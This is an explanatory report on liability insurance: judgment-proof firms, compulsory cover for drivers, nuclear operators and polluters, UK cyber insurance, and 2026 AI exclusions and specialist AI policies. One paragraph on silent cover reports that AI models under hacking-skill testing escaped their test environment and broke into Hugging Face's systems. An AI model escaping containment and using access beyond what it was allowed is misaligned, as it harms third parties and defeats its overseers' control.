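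A smaller policy doesn't solve the problem. Cover of $2 million would cost $20,000, but after a $10 million accident the insurer's money would go to the victims and the firm would still lose everything. The policy protects the firm's own assets only if it covers more than $8 million. But Shavell notes that partial cover can make sense when accidents vary in size, as real ones do. A small firm might well insure against claims it could pay itself, and liability policies often pay for lawyers too. After a subsidy ends, such firms might keep a policy with a low limit that does little for the victims of a serious accident.

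Firms with few assets also have less reason to prevent accidents, because they have less to lose. The firms outside a voluntary pool may therefore be more dangerous than those inside it. In the five-group example, the riskiest firms stayed and the insurer had to raise its price. Here, the insurer could profit from covering careful firms while the firms most likely to hurt someone remain uninsured.

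### Compulsory cover or minimum assets

A government can require firms to buy liability cover for a risky activity, or it can ban firms with assets below a set level from that activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares how these rules affect whether firms take on the activity and how much care they take over it.

Suppose the $2 million firm earns $60,000 a year from the risky activity. Without insurance it goes ahead, because it expects to pay only $20,000 of the $100,000 expected harm. Compulsory full cover makes it pay the whole $100,000, so it stops. If it earned $150,000, it would buy the cover and carry on, which is the better outcome because the activity is worth more than the harm. A rule requiring $10 million of assets would stop the firm in both cases.

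The effect of compulsory cover on care depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose a yearly safety check halves the chance of an accident, from 1% to 0.5%. This reduces expected harm by $50,000, so the check is worth doing whether it costs $5,000 or $30,000, but the firm considers only its own saving.

| Firm's position | What the check saves the firm | Does it if the cost is $5,000? | Does it if the cost is $30,000? |
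|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | $10,000 | Yes | No |
| Full cover, insurer can observe the check | $50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Full cover, insurer can't observe it | $0 | No | No |

Compulsory cover makes a firm more careful if the insurer rewards care with a lower premium, and less careful if the insurer can't. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement does more good than the best asset requirement. When they can't, either may be better. An asset requirement keeps out some firms that should be allowed to operate, but those it lets in still have their own money at stake.

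Partial cover can also weaken the incentive to take care. If a firm worth $2 million pays $50,000 for $5 million of cover, a $10 million accident still bankrupts it. But the firm now has only $1.95 million to lose, so it has slightly less reason to avoid the accident.

Full cover isn't always the right requirement, even when insurers can observe care, because some people can't afford the premium for an activity that is worth more than the harm. Shavell thinks this matters less for firms, which can often borrow against future profits. A duty to insure also tends to do more harm than good when the likely victims are a firm's own customers and they understand the danger, because they will pay less for the product, which already gives the firm a reason to make it safer. This argument is weak for the heater shop, whose customers don't know how often its agent gives dangerous advice.

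Another assumption is that care changes the chance of an accident but not its size. Kim and Koh assume the reverse in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* and find that banning judgment-proof people from the activity can be the best policy.

Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims, which is the usual reason lawmakers give for compulsory cover. Shavell cites a 2002 survey of the US liability system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, and much of the rest went to lawyers. He therefore thinks that better incentives to take care may be the stronger argument for a mandate. If so, a mandate needs another justification in markets where insurers can't observe how much care policyholders take.

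### How many drivers obey

Motor insurance is the most familiar liability mandate. Massachusetts introduced the first such law in the United States in 1927, 22 states had one by 1975, and 45 had one by 1997 (Cohen and Dehejia 2003, *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*). Today every state except New Hampshire requires cover. New Hampshire lets drivers meet other financial responsibility requirements instead, according to NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators.

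Many drivers don't buy the insurance the law requires. The Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025) estimates that 15.4% of US drivers were uninsured in 2023, ranging from 5.7% in Maine to 28.2% in Mississippi. The Council, which insurers fund, presumes that higher premiums have affected the uninsured rate more than lower unemployment and rising incomes have.

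The size of the recent increase is uncertain. The Insurance Research Council's *14 Percent of U.S. Drivers Were Uninsured in 2022, IRC Estimates* (2023) puts the uninsured share of drivers in 2019 at 11.1%, while NAIC quotes a Council estimate of 12.6% for the same year. The Council also estimates the share indirectly, by comparing the number of injury claims involving uninsured drivers with the number involving insured ones. If uninsured drivers cause more accidents than others, this method overstates their share.

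Another 18% of drivers in 2023 were underinsured, meaning their policy was too small to pay for the injuries or damage they might cause. A mandate has to specify an amount of cover, and the share of drivers who are insured is a poor guide to whether that amount is enough. American drivers can buy cover against uninsured and underinsured motorists, so careful drivers end up paying for part of the harm that others cause.

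Cohen and Dehejia also compared states before and after the mandates took effect, leaving out places with "no-fault" systems, where a driver's own insurer pays for injuries and lawsuits are often restricted. A mandate reduced the uninsured share by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%, so about four-fifths of those who would have been uninsured without the law remained uninsured.

Checking insurance when an owner registered a vehicle lowered the uninsured share by a further 1.7 percentage points, while checking it after an accident had no detectable effect. The later check catches only owners who crash, and by then the victim is already hurt. Similarly, a regulator would presumably find more uninsured firms by asking for proof of cover before granting a licence than by asking after something has gone wrong.

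### Do insured drivers cause more deaths?

Cohen and Dehejia also used the mandates to test for moral hazard. They looked only at changes in the uninsured share that resulted from the new laws, because states with many uninsured drivers differ in other ways from states with few, and dangerous roads may themselves lead people to buy insurance. They estimate that each one-percentage-point fall in the uninsured share raised road deaths by about 2%, and conclude that people drove less carefully once the law had made them buy insurance.

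Cohen and Dehejia found no clear change when they directly compared deaths before and after the mandates, although a 2.4-point fall in the uninsured share, at 2% more deaths for each point, would imply an increase of almost 5%. Their main estimate was slightly negative, and an estimate limited to the four years around each law was slightly positive. Neither was statistically significant.

They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law, which offset the extra deaths among newly insured drivers. This is plausible, but the data can't separate how the two groups drove. For a government deciding whether to introduce a mandate, the direct comparison seems the better guide because it includes both groups. It gives little reason to expect a large rise or fall in deaths.

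Cohen and Dehejia (2004) kept the conclusion about moral hazard in the published article. They cite an earlier study by Derrig and colleagues that found no significant effect of compulsory insurance on deaths. A later study, *On the road again traffic fatalities and auto insurance minimums*, used data from 1982 to 2006 and found that increases in the minimum cover states require went with higher death rates.

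Motor insurers can charge more after a crash, but they can't watch most of what a driver does. Drivers also risk their own lives, so they have a strong reason to be careful regardless of their insurance. A firm whose product injures only other people doesn't have that reason, so insurance could affect its behaviour more.

### Which drivers stay with an insurer

Researchers usually test for adverse selection in motor insurance by asking whether drivers who choose more cover have more accidents than similar drivers who choose less. *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanie, 2000) found no such link among French drivers with less than three years' experience. A later paper, *Asymmetric information in insurance* (Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues), found one in a French dataset.

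Driving experience may explain much of the disagreement. Cohen (2003), in *Asymmetric Information and Learning*, used records of more than 200,000 policies from an Israeli insurer. Among customers who had been driving for at least three years before joining, those who chose a low deductible, and so had more cover, had more accidents. New drivers showed no such pattern, perhaps because they didn't yet know how risky they were.

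The link also faded and eventually disappeared as the insurer got to know its customers. The published version, Cohen (2005), likewise finds the link only among customers with enough years of driving experience. Cohen acknowledges that moral hazard could also produce the link, although it doesn't easily explain why the link changes over time.

In a subsidised trial of a new kind of cover, selection may be weak at the start, when neither the firms nor the insurer knows much about the risk. By the time the subsidy ends, firms may have learned whether they are likely to claim. Whether this leads to adverse selection depends on how much the insurer has also learned and whether it can adjust each firm's price.

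The Israeli insurer could adjust its prices. Cohen (2008), in *Asymmetric Learning in Repeated Contracting*, found that its customers with poor claims records tended to leave and those with good records tended to stay. In Indonesia, by contrast, families that had claimed more were more likely to keep paying. JKN charged every family the same premium for the same class of cover, so a family that expected large bills had a strong reason to stay.

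Israeli drivers with bad records could switch insurers and pay less than their old insurer would charge, because insurers did not share claims records and many customers failed to mention past accidents when they switched. Drivers with clean records couldn't easily prove this to a rival, so their insurer could keep them without lowering their premiums by the full amount it saved on claims. Insurers' profits on repeat customers came from those with good records.

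Evidence from other markets partly supports this. In Singapore, where insurers share some information, *A Test of Asymmetric Learning in Competitive Insurance With Partial Information Sharing* also found that low-risk drivers stayed longer with their insurer. Kofman and Nini (2013), in *Do Insurance Companies Possess an Informational Monopoly?*, found that average risk fell the longer customers stayed, but that information available to rivals explained the whole difference. Sharing claims records seems to remove much of the existing insurer's advantage.

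These studies measure whether a customer stays with one company, not whether the customer stays insured. A driver who leaves to escape a bad record usually buys another policy. A sponsor who counted renewals at a single insurer after a trial could report poor retention when most firms were still insured elsewhere. The sponsor could also wrongly conclude that the risky firms had given up cover, when they had only moved to a competitor that knew less about them.

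### Nuclear operators: a mandate on a few large firms

A nuclear accident could cost far more than most power companies own. Shavell's 1986 article gives the hypothetical example of a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addresses this by making financial protection a condition of a reactor's licence.

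For large commercial reactors, the money comes in layers:

- **Private insurance.** The operator must hold $500 million of liability cover for each site.
- **Payments from the whole industry.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. No operator has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in any one year. With roughly 95 reactors taking part, this layer comes to about $15 billion.
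- **Anything above that.** The Act caps the industry's liability at the total of the first two layers, apart from a small surcharge that can go towards legal costs and claims. Congress has undertaken to consider what further compensation to provide.

The industry layer costs operators very little until there is an accident, but a company with ten reactors could then owe almost $1.6 billion for another operator's mistake. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. The maximum contribution is the same for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one, so the safest operators would have good reason to leave if joining were voluntary, but they must take part to keep their licences.

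In 1957, the Act required operators to hold $60 million of private cover, the most that insurers would then offer, and the federal government promised to pay up to $500 million more in return for a small fee. Under a 1975 amendment, contributions from other operators replaced the federal layer, which had ended for large commercial reactors by the early 1980s. The industry stayed covered after the government withdrew, but the law required it to, so this does not show whether operators had come to value the cover.

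The government did not withdraw completely, however. The cap on liability is in effect a permanent subsidy to operators, because victims or taxpayers would bear the costs above it in a very large accident.

Compulsory cover could also create moral hazard. Shavell imagines a utility with a net worth of $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its staff, the utility may spend less on training than it would with its own $200 million at risk. In practice, US safety inspectors visit nuclear plants regularly and can order changes, so the insurance does not have to provide all the incentive to take care.

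Compulsory cover is much easier to enforce for nuclear reactors than for drivers. The regulator has fewer than 100 reactors to check, knows where each one is, and can shut down any that lacks cover. Some proposals to require AI developers to carry insurance borrow from this design. It would be harder to apply to thousands of small, unlicensed firms that could not credibly promise to pay large sums after another firm's accident.

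### Polluters in China

China's pollution liability insurance covers many more firms, and the government moved in stages towards making it compulsory. In 2007, the national environment agency and the insurance regulator launched pilot schemes for cover for pollution harm to third parties. Participation was largely voluntary, and some local governments paid part of the premium.

In 2013, the two bodies issued guidance on compulsory insurance pilots for firms in high-risk industries, including those that handle heavy metals. No national law yet required these firms to insure, so the guidance relied on indirect pressure. Officials could consider a firm's insurance status when issuing pollution permits, and they could tell banks which firms had failed to buy cover. Insured firms could get priority for environmental funding. The arrangement was closer to a weakly enforced mandate than to a free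 choice. A 2020 revision of the solid waste law then required insurance for firms that collect, store, transport, use or dispose of hazardous waste.

We would expect this sequence from the judgment-proof problem. A small chemical plant that could poison a river has much the same reason to refuse full-price cover as the $2 million firm, and a temporary subsidy would not remove that reason. But governments also make insurance compulsory in response to serious spills or to protect public budgets, so the change of policy does not prove that the subsidies failed.

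It is unclear how many Chinese firms renewed after a local subsidy ended. A count of policies sold would not show whether the subsidy had a lasting effect, because firms might have bought cover only for the discount or to please the officials who issue their permits. Comparing these firms with ones that never had a subsidy would isolate its effect only if both groups faced the same pressure from officials.

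## Cyber insurance: a voluntary market and free cover with a UK certificate

In China, officials pressed polluters to insure years before a national law required it. Cyber insurance pays for losses from data breaches, ransomware and other attacks on computer systems. It has also spread largely without a legal mandate, but much of the pressure to buy it comes from a firm's own customers. According to CSIS, the first specialist insurers of AI harm are closely following how this market developed.

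### How firms came to buy cyber cover

*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) dates the cyber insurance market to the mid-to-late 1990s, though it grew fastest in the past decade. Insurers began to exclude some computer-related losses from general policies in the late 1990s, and a specialist market for separate cyber policies developed in the 2010s.

An exclusion leaves a gap in a firm's cover, but the firm won't pay to fill it unless it expects a loss. A California law passed in 2002 helped create that expectation by making companies report breaches of residents' personal information. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, explain that people could then find out about breaches and sue. They cite a 2015 study in which breached firms spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detection and investigation,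 and $170,000 on telling the people affected. Insurers first covered the legal costs and later added cover for ransomware and other attacks.

Lawyers, forensic investigators and other specialists hired after an attack now account for about 52% of claims spending, according to Pain and Romanosky, and insurers' payouts cover close to 70% of what an incident costs a small or medium-sized firm. Even a judgment-proof firm might want this help, because it needs its own systems back. The argument that firms with few assets will refuse liability cover is therefore weaker when the policy also includes first-party cover.

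Some firms buy cyber insurance only because a contract with a customer or supplier requires it, and Pain and Romanosky say that some companies without such a clause go uninsured. The clause works like a small private mandate. A customer that asks for proof of insurance before signing is checking at a useful time, as US states did when they asked for proof before registering a vehicle. The supplier will stay insured for as long as it wants the contract, even if it sees little value in the policy.

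### Who holds cover and who keeps it

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by DSIT, the UK's technology department, found that 47% of businesses had some form of cyber insurance in late 2025. Most of these had it as part of a wider policy.

| Size of business | Cyber cover within a wider policy | Separate cyber policy |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 staff) | 37% | 8% |
| Small (10–49) | 40% | 15% |
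| Medium (50–249) | 36% | 24% |
| Large (250 or more) | 22% | 32% |
| All businesses | 37% | 10% |

Another 22% of businesses didn't know whether they had cover, although the interviewers spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security. Among businesses without cover, 39% hadn't known that cyber insurance existed, 34% said it wasn't a budget priority, and only 19% said it was too expensive. A letter telling these firms what they could buy might do more for them than a discount.

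A second official survey, the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), measures retention by interviewing the same organisations repeatedly. It samples businesses with at least 50 staff and charities with incomes above £1 million. Of the organisations with a separate cyber policy at their first interview, 98% still had some form of cyber cover at their second. Among all organisations with any cyber cover at their first interview, the figure was 90%.

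These rates are far higher than those in Ghana or Indonesia, but most of these organisations had presumably chosen to buy at full price, or had to buy to keep a customer. The rates are therefore weak evidence about firms that join only because of a discount. The 98% also includes any organisation that replaced its separate policy with a clause in a general one, which may pay out much less. Some of the apparent losses of cover may be reporting errors, since a new manager might not know what the previous one had bought.

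There is little direct evidence on who drops out when premiums rise. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that in 2019 and 2020 an unexpected wave of ransomware claims led insurers to double or triple premiums for many policyholders. The UK survey started in 2021, so it has no figures from before the increases. If UK firms faced similar rises and many then gave up their cover, the uninsured share of businesses should have grown over the next two years, but it was 13% in 2021, 11% in 2022 and 13% in 2023.

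By 2025 the share of firms without cyber insurance had reached 16%. Some of these firms may simply have learned that they had no cover, since the share that didn't know whether they were insured had fallen from 34% in 2021 to 13%. Better knowledge probably also explains part of the rise in the insured share, from 53% to 71%. The published results do not link firms' decisions to their premiums or risk, so they cannot show whether safer firms were more likely to drop their cover.

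### Whether insurers made their clients safer

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which protections worked and offer discounts to firms that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers helped clients pay for incidents and limit their legal liability, but did little to improve their security.

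Their explanation starts with pricing. Most insurers set premiums by a firm's revenue and industry because they can't measure its security well. Two retailers with the same turnover may therefore pay the same premium even if only one tests its backups, which can lead to adverse selection.

Insurers ask about security, usually in a long questionnaire. But a firm can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it has left this switched off on some old accounts. Finding those accounts takes technical experts. An insurer that insists on a thorough inspection also risks losing the client to a competitor with a shorter questionnaire.

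Insurers have learned less from claims than officials hoped. Firms did not have to report most kinds of attack, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. Even after paying a claim, an insurer may not know which safeguards the client lacked. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers insurers supply to oversee investigations sometimes prefer not to record the missing safeguards, in case someone suing the client obtains the record.

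Pain and Romanosky are more optimistic. They cite a Delinea survey in which 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them, and a Sophos survey in which 76% had invested more in their defences to apply. Both Delinea and Sophos sell security products, and neither figure shows that clients had fewer breaches afterwards. The evidence that insurers sometimes impose minimum standards is better. Allianz refused to cover an airport that had no multi-factor authentication for remote access, among other weaknesses. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* credits insurers' caution in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

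These accounts can be reconciled, because an insurer can refuse the worst applicants and still charge everyone it accepts much the same price. Clients then have a reason to meet the minimum standard but little reason to exceed it. Pain and Romanosky accept that insurers struggle to tell clients' risks apart. They also point out that a $10,000 saving on a policy with a $100,000 limit is unlikely to persuade a firm to spend $100,000 on security.

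CSIS draws a different lesson from the same history. The cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and in that time insurers never developed a reliable way to verify what clients said about their security. CSIS proposes that the US government build a shared database of AI incidents and that governments license independent organisations to check firms' safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that incident data is needed, and think compulsory reporting 20 years ago would have strengthened cyber insurance. They doubt that insurers will gather the data themselves, and they want direct regulation of AI.

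Better verification would help insurers set prices, but it wouldn't stop clients from choosing the insurer that asks the fewest questions. A common certificate might stop them if enough customers or governments demanded it. The UK has had one for cyber security since 2014, and it comes with insurance.

### Cyber Essentials and its free policy

The Cyber Essentials scheme checks five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who can use which accounts, and protection against malicious software. For the standard certificate, a firm assesses itself and a licensed body verifies its answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds an independent technical audit. Both certificates last 12 months, and some government contracts require one.

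IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* sets out who gets the free policy. IASME runs the scheme for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency. An organisation qualifies if it certifies all of its operations, has its legal home in the UK or the Crown Dependencies, and has a yearly turnover below £20 million. It must also opt in, which doesn't change the price of the certificate.

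The insurer, AIG, pays up to £25,000 in total. The policy covers liability for security and privacy failures, as well as first-party costs for legal and technical help, data recovery, extortion threats and profits lost while a network is down. It also covers defence costs in regulatory investigations, and fines where the law allows. It excludes money stolen electronically, and the policyholder normally pays the first £1,000 of a claim. The policy includes a 24-hour helpline, which may be worth more than the £25,000 to a small firm with no IT staff.

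UK certification bodies issued 46,245 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026, almost 20% more than the year before. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) tabulates these figures from government data, and CyberSmart is in the certification business. An estimated 52% of large employers, 24% of medium-sized ones, 7% of small ones and 1.4% of micro firms hold a certificate, though these shares are inexact because one organisation can hold several. The free policy is meant for smaller firms, but the scheme has reached few of them.

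The number of firms with the insurance is less clear. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders, and 55% said they had qualified for the policy and opted in. Some of them already had other cyber cover and regarded the policy as an extra layer, so counting free policies would overstate how many firms the scheme had newly insured.

### How many firms renew

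CyberSmart estimates the renewal rate by dividing recertifications in a quarter by all certificates issued in the same quarter a year earlier. For April to June 2026, that is 8,455 divided by 9,967, or 85%. The rate has ranged from 85% to 90% since mid-2024. This only approximates retention, because the data do not follow individual firms.

The longitudinal survey gives a much lower figure of 61%. Of the medium-sized and large organisations that said they followed Cyber Essentials at their first interview, 39% did not say so at their second. The UK government warns that some of them had moved to Cyber Essentials Plus or an international standard. The survey also relies on what managers say, while CyberSmart's calculation uses certificates, so the true renewal rate is probably closer to 85% than to 61%.

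Firms may renew for reasons unrelated to insurance. In the year to June 2026, about 29% of certificates went to organisations that said someone else required one. Commercial contracts accounted for about 12%, government contracts for 11% and insurers' demands for only 2%. The largest group, about 40%, wanted to reassure customers. The data don't include the free policy as a reason, so they don't show how many firms it attracts.

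### Do certified firms claim less?

NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to make a cyber insurance claim. The government's figure rose to 80% a year later and to 92% by 2024. In a speech reported in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, the cyber security minister cited the 92% as evidence that the scheme was working.

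*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an NCSC article by Anne W, attributes the 92% to the provider of the free insurance. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) repeats the figure without explaining the method. DSIT gives slightly more detail about the 80%, which compares certified organisations with others that have the same policy but no certificate. None of these sources gives the number of claims or says whether the two groups were similar in size or industry.

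Suppose careful firms make 1 claim a year per 100 policies and careless firms make 5, and that the certificate changes nobody's behaviour. If all the careful firms get certified and none of the careless ones do, certified firms will make 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones, even though the certificate has prevented no claims.

DSIT's evaluation offers some evidence of this kind of selection. Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have put the five protections in place anyway. They also rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never had a certificate, though the scheme may have made holders more aware of the danger. The comparison group could be unusual too. A firm without a certificate presumably has to pay for the policy that certified firms get free, and may buy it because it expects to claim.

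On the other hand, 35% of holders said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, so those firms did not all seek out the certificate because they were careful. The certificate's protections also seem to work in technical tests. DSIT cites a 2015 study in which they dealt with 99% of the internet-based weaknesses examined, although a firm can still lose money when an employee falls for a convincing email.

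St James's Place made Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory across its partner network, which removes much of the selection problem because careless partners could not opt out. IASME says the company reported about 80% fewer security incidents, but there was no comparison group, and the company may have improved its security in other ways at the same time. The certificate probably reduces claims, likely by less than 92%, but the published figures aren't enough to estimate the effect.

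### Cover that ends only with the certificate

The free policy could work like a subsidised trial if it led firms to buy fuller cover with their own money. Certificate holders with a turnover of up to £10 million can raise their limit to £100,000 for about £306 a year, or to £250,000 for £547. For holders with a turnover between £10 million and £20 million, the same limits cost about £1,347 and £1,679. IASME says that "many" holders do this but gives no number. In its evaluation, DSIT asked holders how much they valued the free policy, and the average score was 6.6 out of 10. DSIT did not report how many went on to buy more cover. Nobody appears to have measured this, or compared it with what similar firms without the free policy buy.

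The top-up prices also fit Schwarcz and Wolff's account, because they depend only on turnover and the limit chosen. Elsewhere, some insurers give discounts to certified firms, according to NCSC's *Cyber insurance guidance*.

Bundling differs from a temporary subsidy because the buyer never faces a separate price for the insurance. Suppose a certificate costs a firm £400 and helps it win work worth £3,000. The firm values the insurance at £20, and the insurer needs £40 to provide it. After a free trial year, the firm would drop the insurance rather than pay £40. If the cover comes with the certificate, the firm stays insured even if it never values the policy at more than £20. It will lose the cover if it stops needing the certificate, because the policy can't be renewed separately.

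This arrangement should reduce adverse selection among certified firms, because most of them apply to get the certificate rather than because they expect to claim. It doesn't help firms that can't or don't want to meet the five requirements, which may well be the most likely to suffer a breach.

Two groups could provide evidence about what happens when free help ends. The first is firms whose turnover reaches £20 million, which lose their right to the free policy at the next renewal and must then decide whether to buy their own. The second is the 311 small and vulnerable organisations in an IASME programme that helped them get Cyber Essentials Plus at no cost. The programme's summary reports how many got the certificate, but not how many later paid to renew it.

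## Cover for AI harms in 2026: exclusions in the United States and premium subsidies in China

Many US insurers are preparing to exclude AI from general policies, as they once did with computer-related losses, while a few specialist insurers sell separate AI cover at full price. China's government wants insurers to cover more AI risks, and some Chinese cities pay part of the premium for related insurance.

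### What the standard exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use. Its three optional exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026, and PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the text of each. The last column of the table shows how each exclusion applies to the case of the customer who went to hospital after the heater shop's agent gave dangerous advice.

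| Form | What it removes | Effect on the hospital claim |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, from a general liability policy | Probably no cover |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury (such as defamation), from a general liability policy | No change |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, from separate cover for products and completed work | Probably no cover under that part |

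A firm told that its policy has "the AI exclusion" therefore still needs to find out which of the three it is. None of them affects the usage charges that the looping agent ran up, because a general liability policy wouldn't cover those anyway.

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI broadly, as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. A program that only answers a loan application with "approve" or "reject" arguably creates a response, although few engineers would call it generative.

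The forms also apply to any injury "arising out of" generative AI. Fumes from a heater injured the customer, and the agent's advice was one of several causes. US courts have often held that "arising out of" requires only a loose causal link, which would favour the insurer here. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over the new exclusions, and as of July no leading case had settled how to read them.

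The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors. According to CSIS, it bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a client sues an accountant over a wrong tax return and alleges that the accountant relied on a chatbot. Read literally, the exclusion could remove cover for that claim even if the accountant used no AI.

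### How many firms have lost cover

More than 60 US insurance groups filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and most used the ISO forms. The groups include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. In April, the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

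The 80% is a share of requests, and one insurance group can file many of them through different subsidiaries in different states. It does not mean that 80% of insurers exclude AI, let alone that 80% of firms have lost cover. Approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

In July, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). By September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) put the number of general liability policies with the exclusion in the thousands. Even several thousand would be a small share of a market with millions of business customers.

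AI exclusions are probably more widespread than state filings show, because the filings mostly cover "admitted" insurers, which are licensed by the state and file their policy wording there. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* describes filings in every state except Minnesota. It also cites a finding that no admitted insurer sells building contractors a separate policy to replace the AI cover they lose.

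Insurers also have reasons to limit AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects most kinds of policy to get some form of AI exclusion quickly, but says a broad one makes a policy harder to sell when nearly every client uses AI. Some insurers may prefer to charge extra instead. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

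### Silent cover and the demand for a separate policy

If a policy doesn't exclude AI harms, it may cover them without mentioning them, which is known as silent cover. A July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that arranges AI insurance, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent and unpriced. The exact share is doubtful because AIUC has a commercial interest in explicit cover and nobody can measure silent exposure directly. But the reinsurance broker Lockton Re also concluded in February that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks.

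Silent cover can fail when a firm makes a claim. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A later review, with input from about 700 heads of security, included advice for firms to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

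The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS accepts that recent product launches give this view some support, but wants insurers to declare for each type of policy whether AI is covered, excluded or not mentioned. Lloyd's of London phased in a similar rule for cyber losses from 2020.

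Silent cover reduces what a firm should pay for a separate AI policy. Suppose the heater shop expects AI-related claims of $3,000 a year, and its general policy would pay $2,500 of that. A specialist policy that covers everything adds only $500 of expected payouts. If the general insurer excludes AI claims at the next renewal, the same specialist policy adds $3,000. Demand for AI cover could therefore rise sharply during a subsidised trial because of new exclusions, and a sponsor with no comparison group would probably attribute the rise to the trial.

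Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies and that many have lost AI cover anyway (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). This is a vendor's impression of the market, and there seems to be no public count of how many firms hold a separate AI policy.

### What the specialist policies pay for

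The specialists differ most in what triggers a payout. The table draws on CSIS and on *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body. A dash marks a detail that neither source gives.

| Provider | What makes the policy pay | Highest limit | Checks on the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | The model's measured performance falls below an agreed level | – | Experts assess the model, and its error rate helps set the price |
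| Armilla | Legal costs and liabilities from a model's errors or underperformance, including some regulatory violations | $25 million | – |
| Testudo | A lawsuit or other claim made while the policy is in force | – | – |
| AIUC | – | $50 million | Certification, with outside tests every quarter |
| CFC | Depends on the policy, since CFC wrote AI cover into seven existing product lines | – | – |

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018, and the version that covers a firm's own losses pays without a lawsuit. For example, a lender might agree with Munich Re that its mortgage-screening model will be wrong in at most 3% of cases, and be paid if the error rate reaches 5%. This avoids arguments about fault, but someone has to determine which answers were wrong, which is fairly easy for a yes-or-no screening tool and much harder for an agent that chats with customers about heaters.

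Testudo's "claims-made" trigger matters a great deal for retention. Suppose the shop's customer goes to hospital in November, during a subsidised year, the shop lets the policy lapse in January, and the customer sues in March. The claim arrives after the policy has ended, so the insurer normally owes nothing unless the shop has paid for an extended reporting period. Some firms would therefore renew to protect themselves against mistakes they had already made, and high retention would partly reflect the design of the contract. A victim could also lose out even though the shop was insured on the day of the injury.

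AIUC's cover depends on certification against AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents. The voice-generation company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026. The arrangement resembles the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, but has more frequent checks and much higher cover limits. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that start-ups like AIUC are growing because young AI companies need to reassure wary business customers. Trout works for AIUC but did the underlying research before joining. If Trout is right, many early buyers are AI vendors trying to win contracts, so their renewal rates would be a poor guide to whether a shop that buys AI as a tool would renew.

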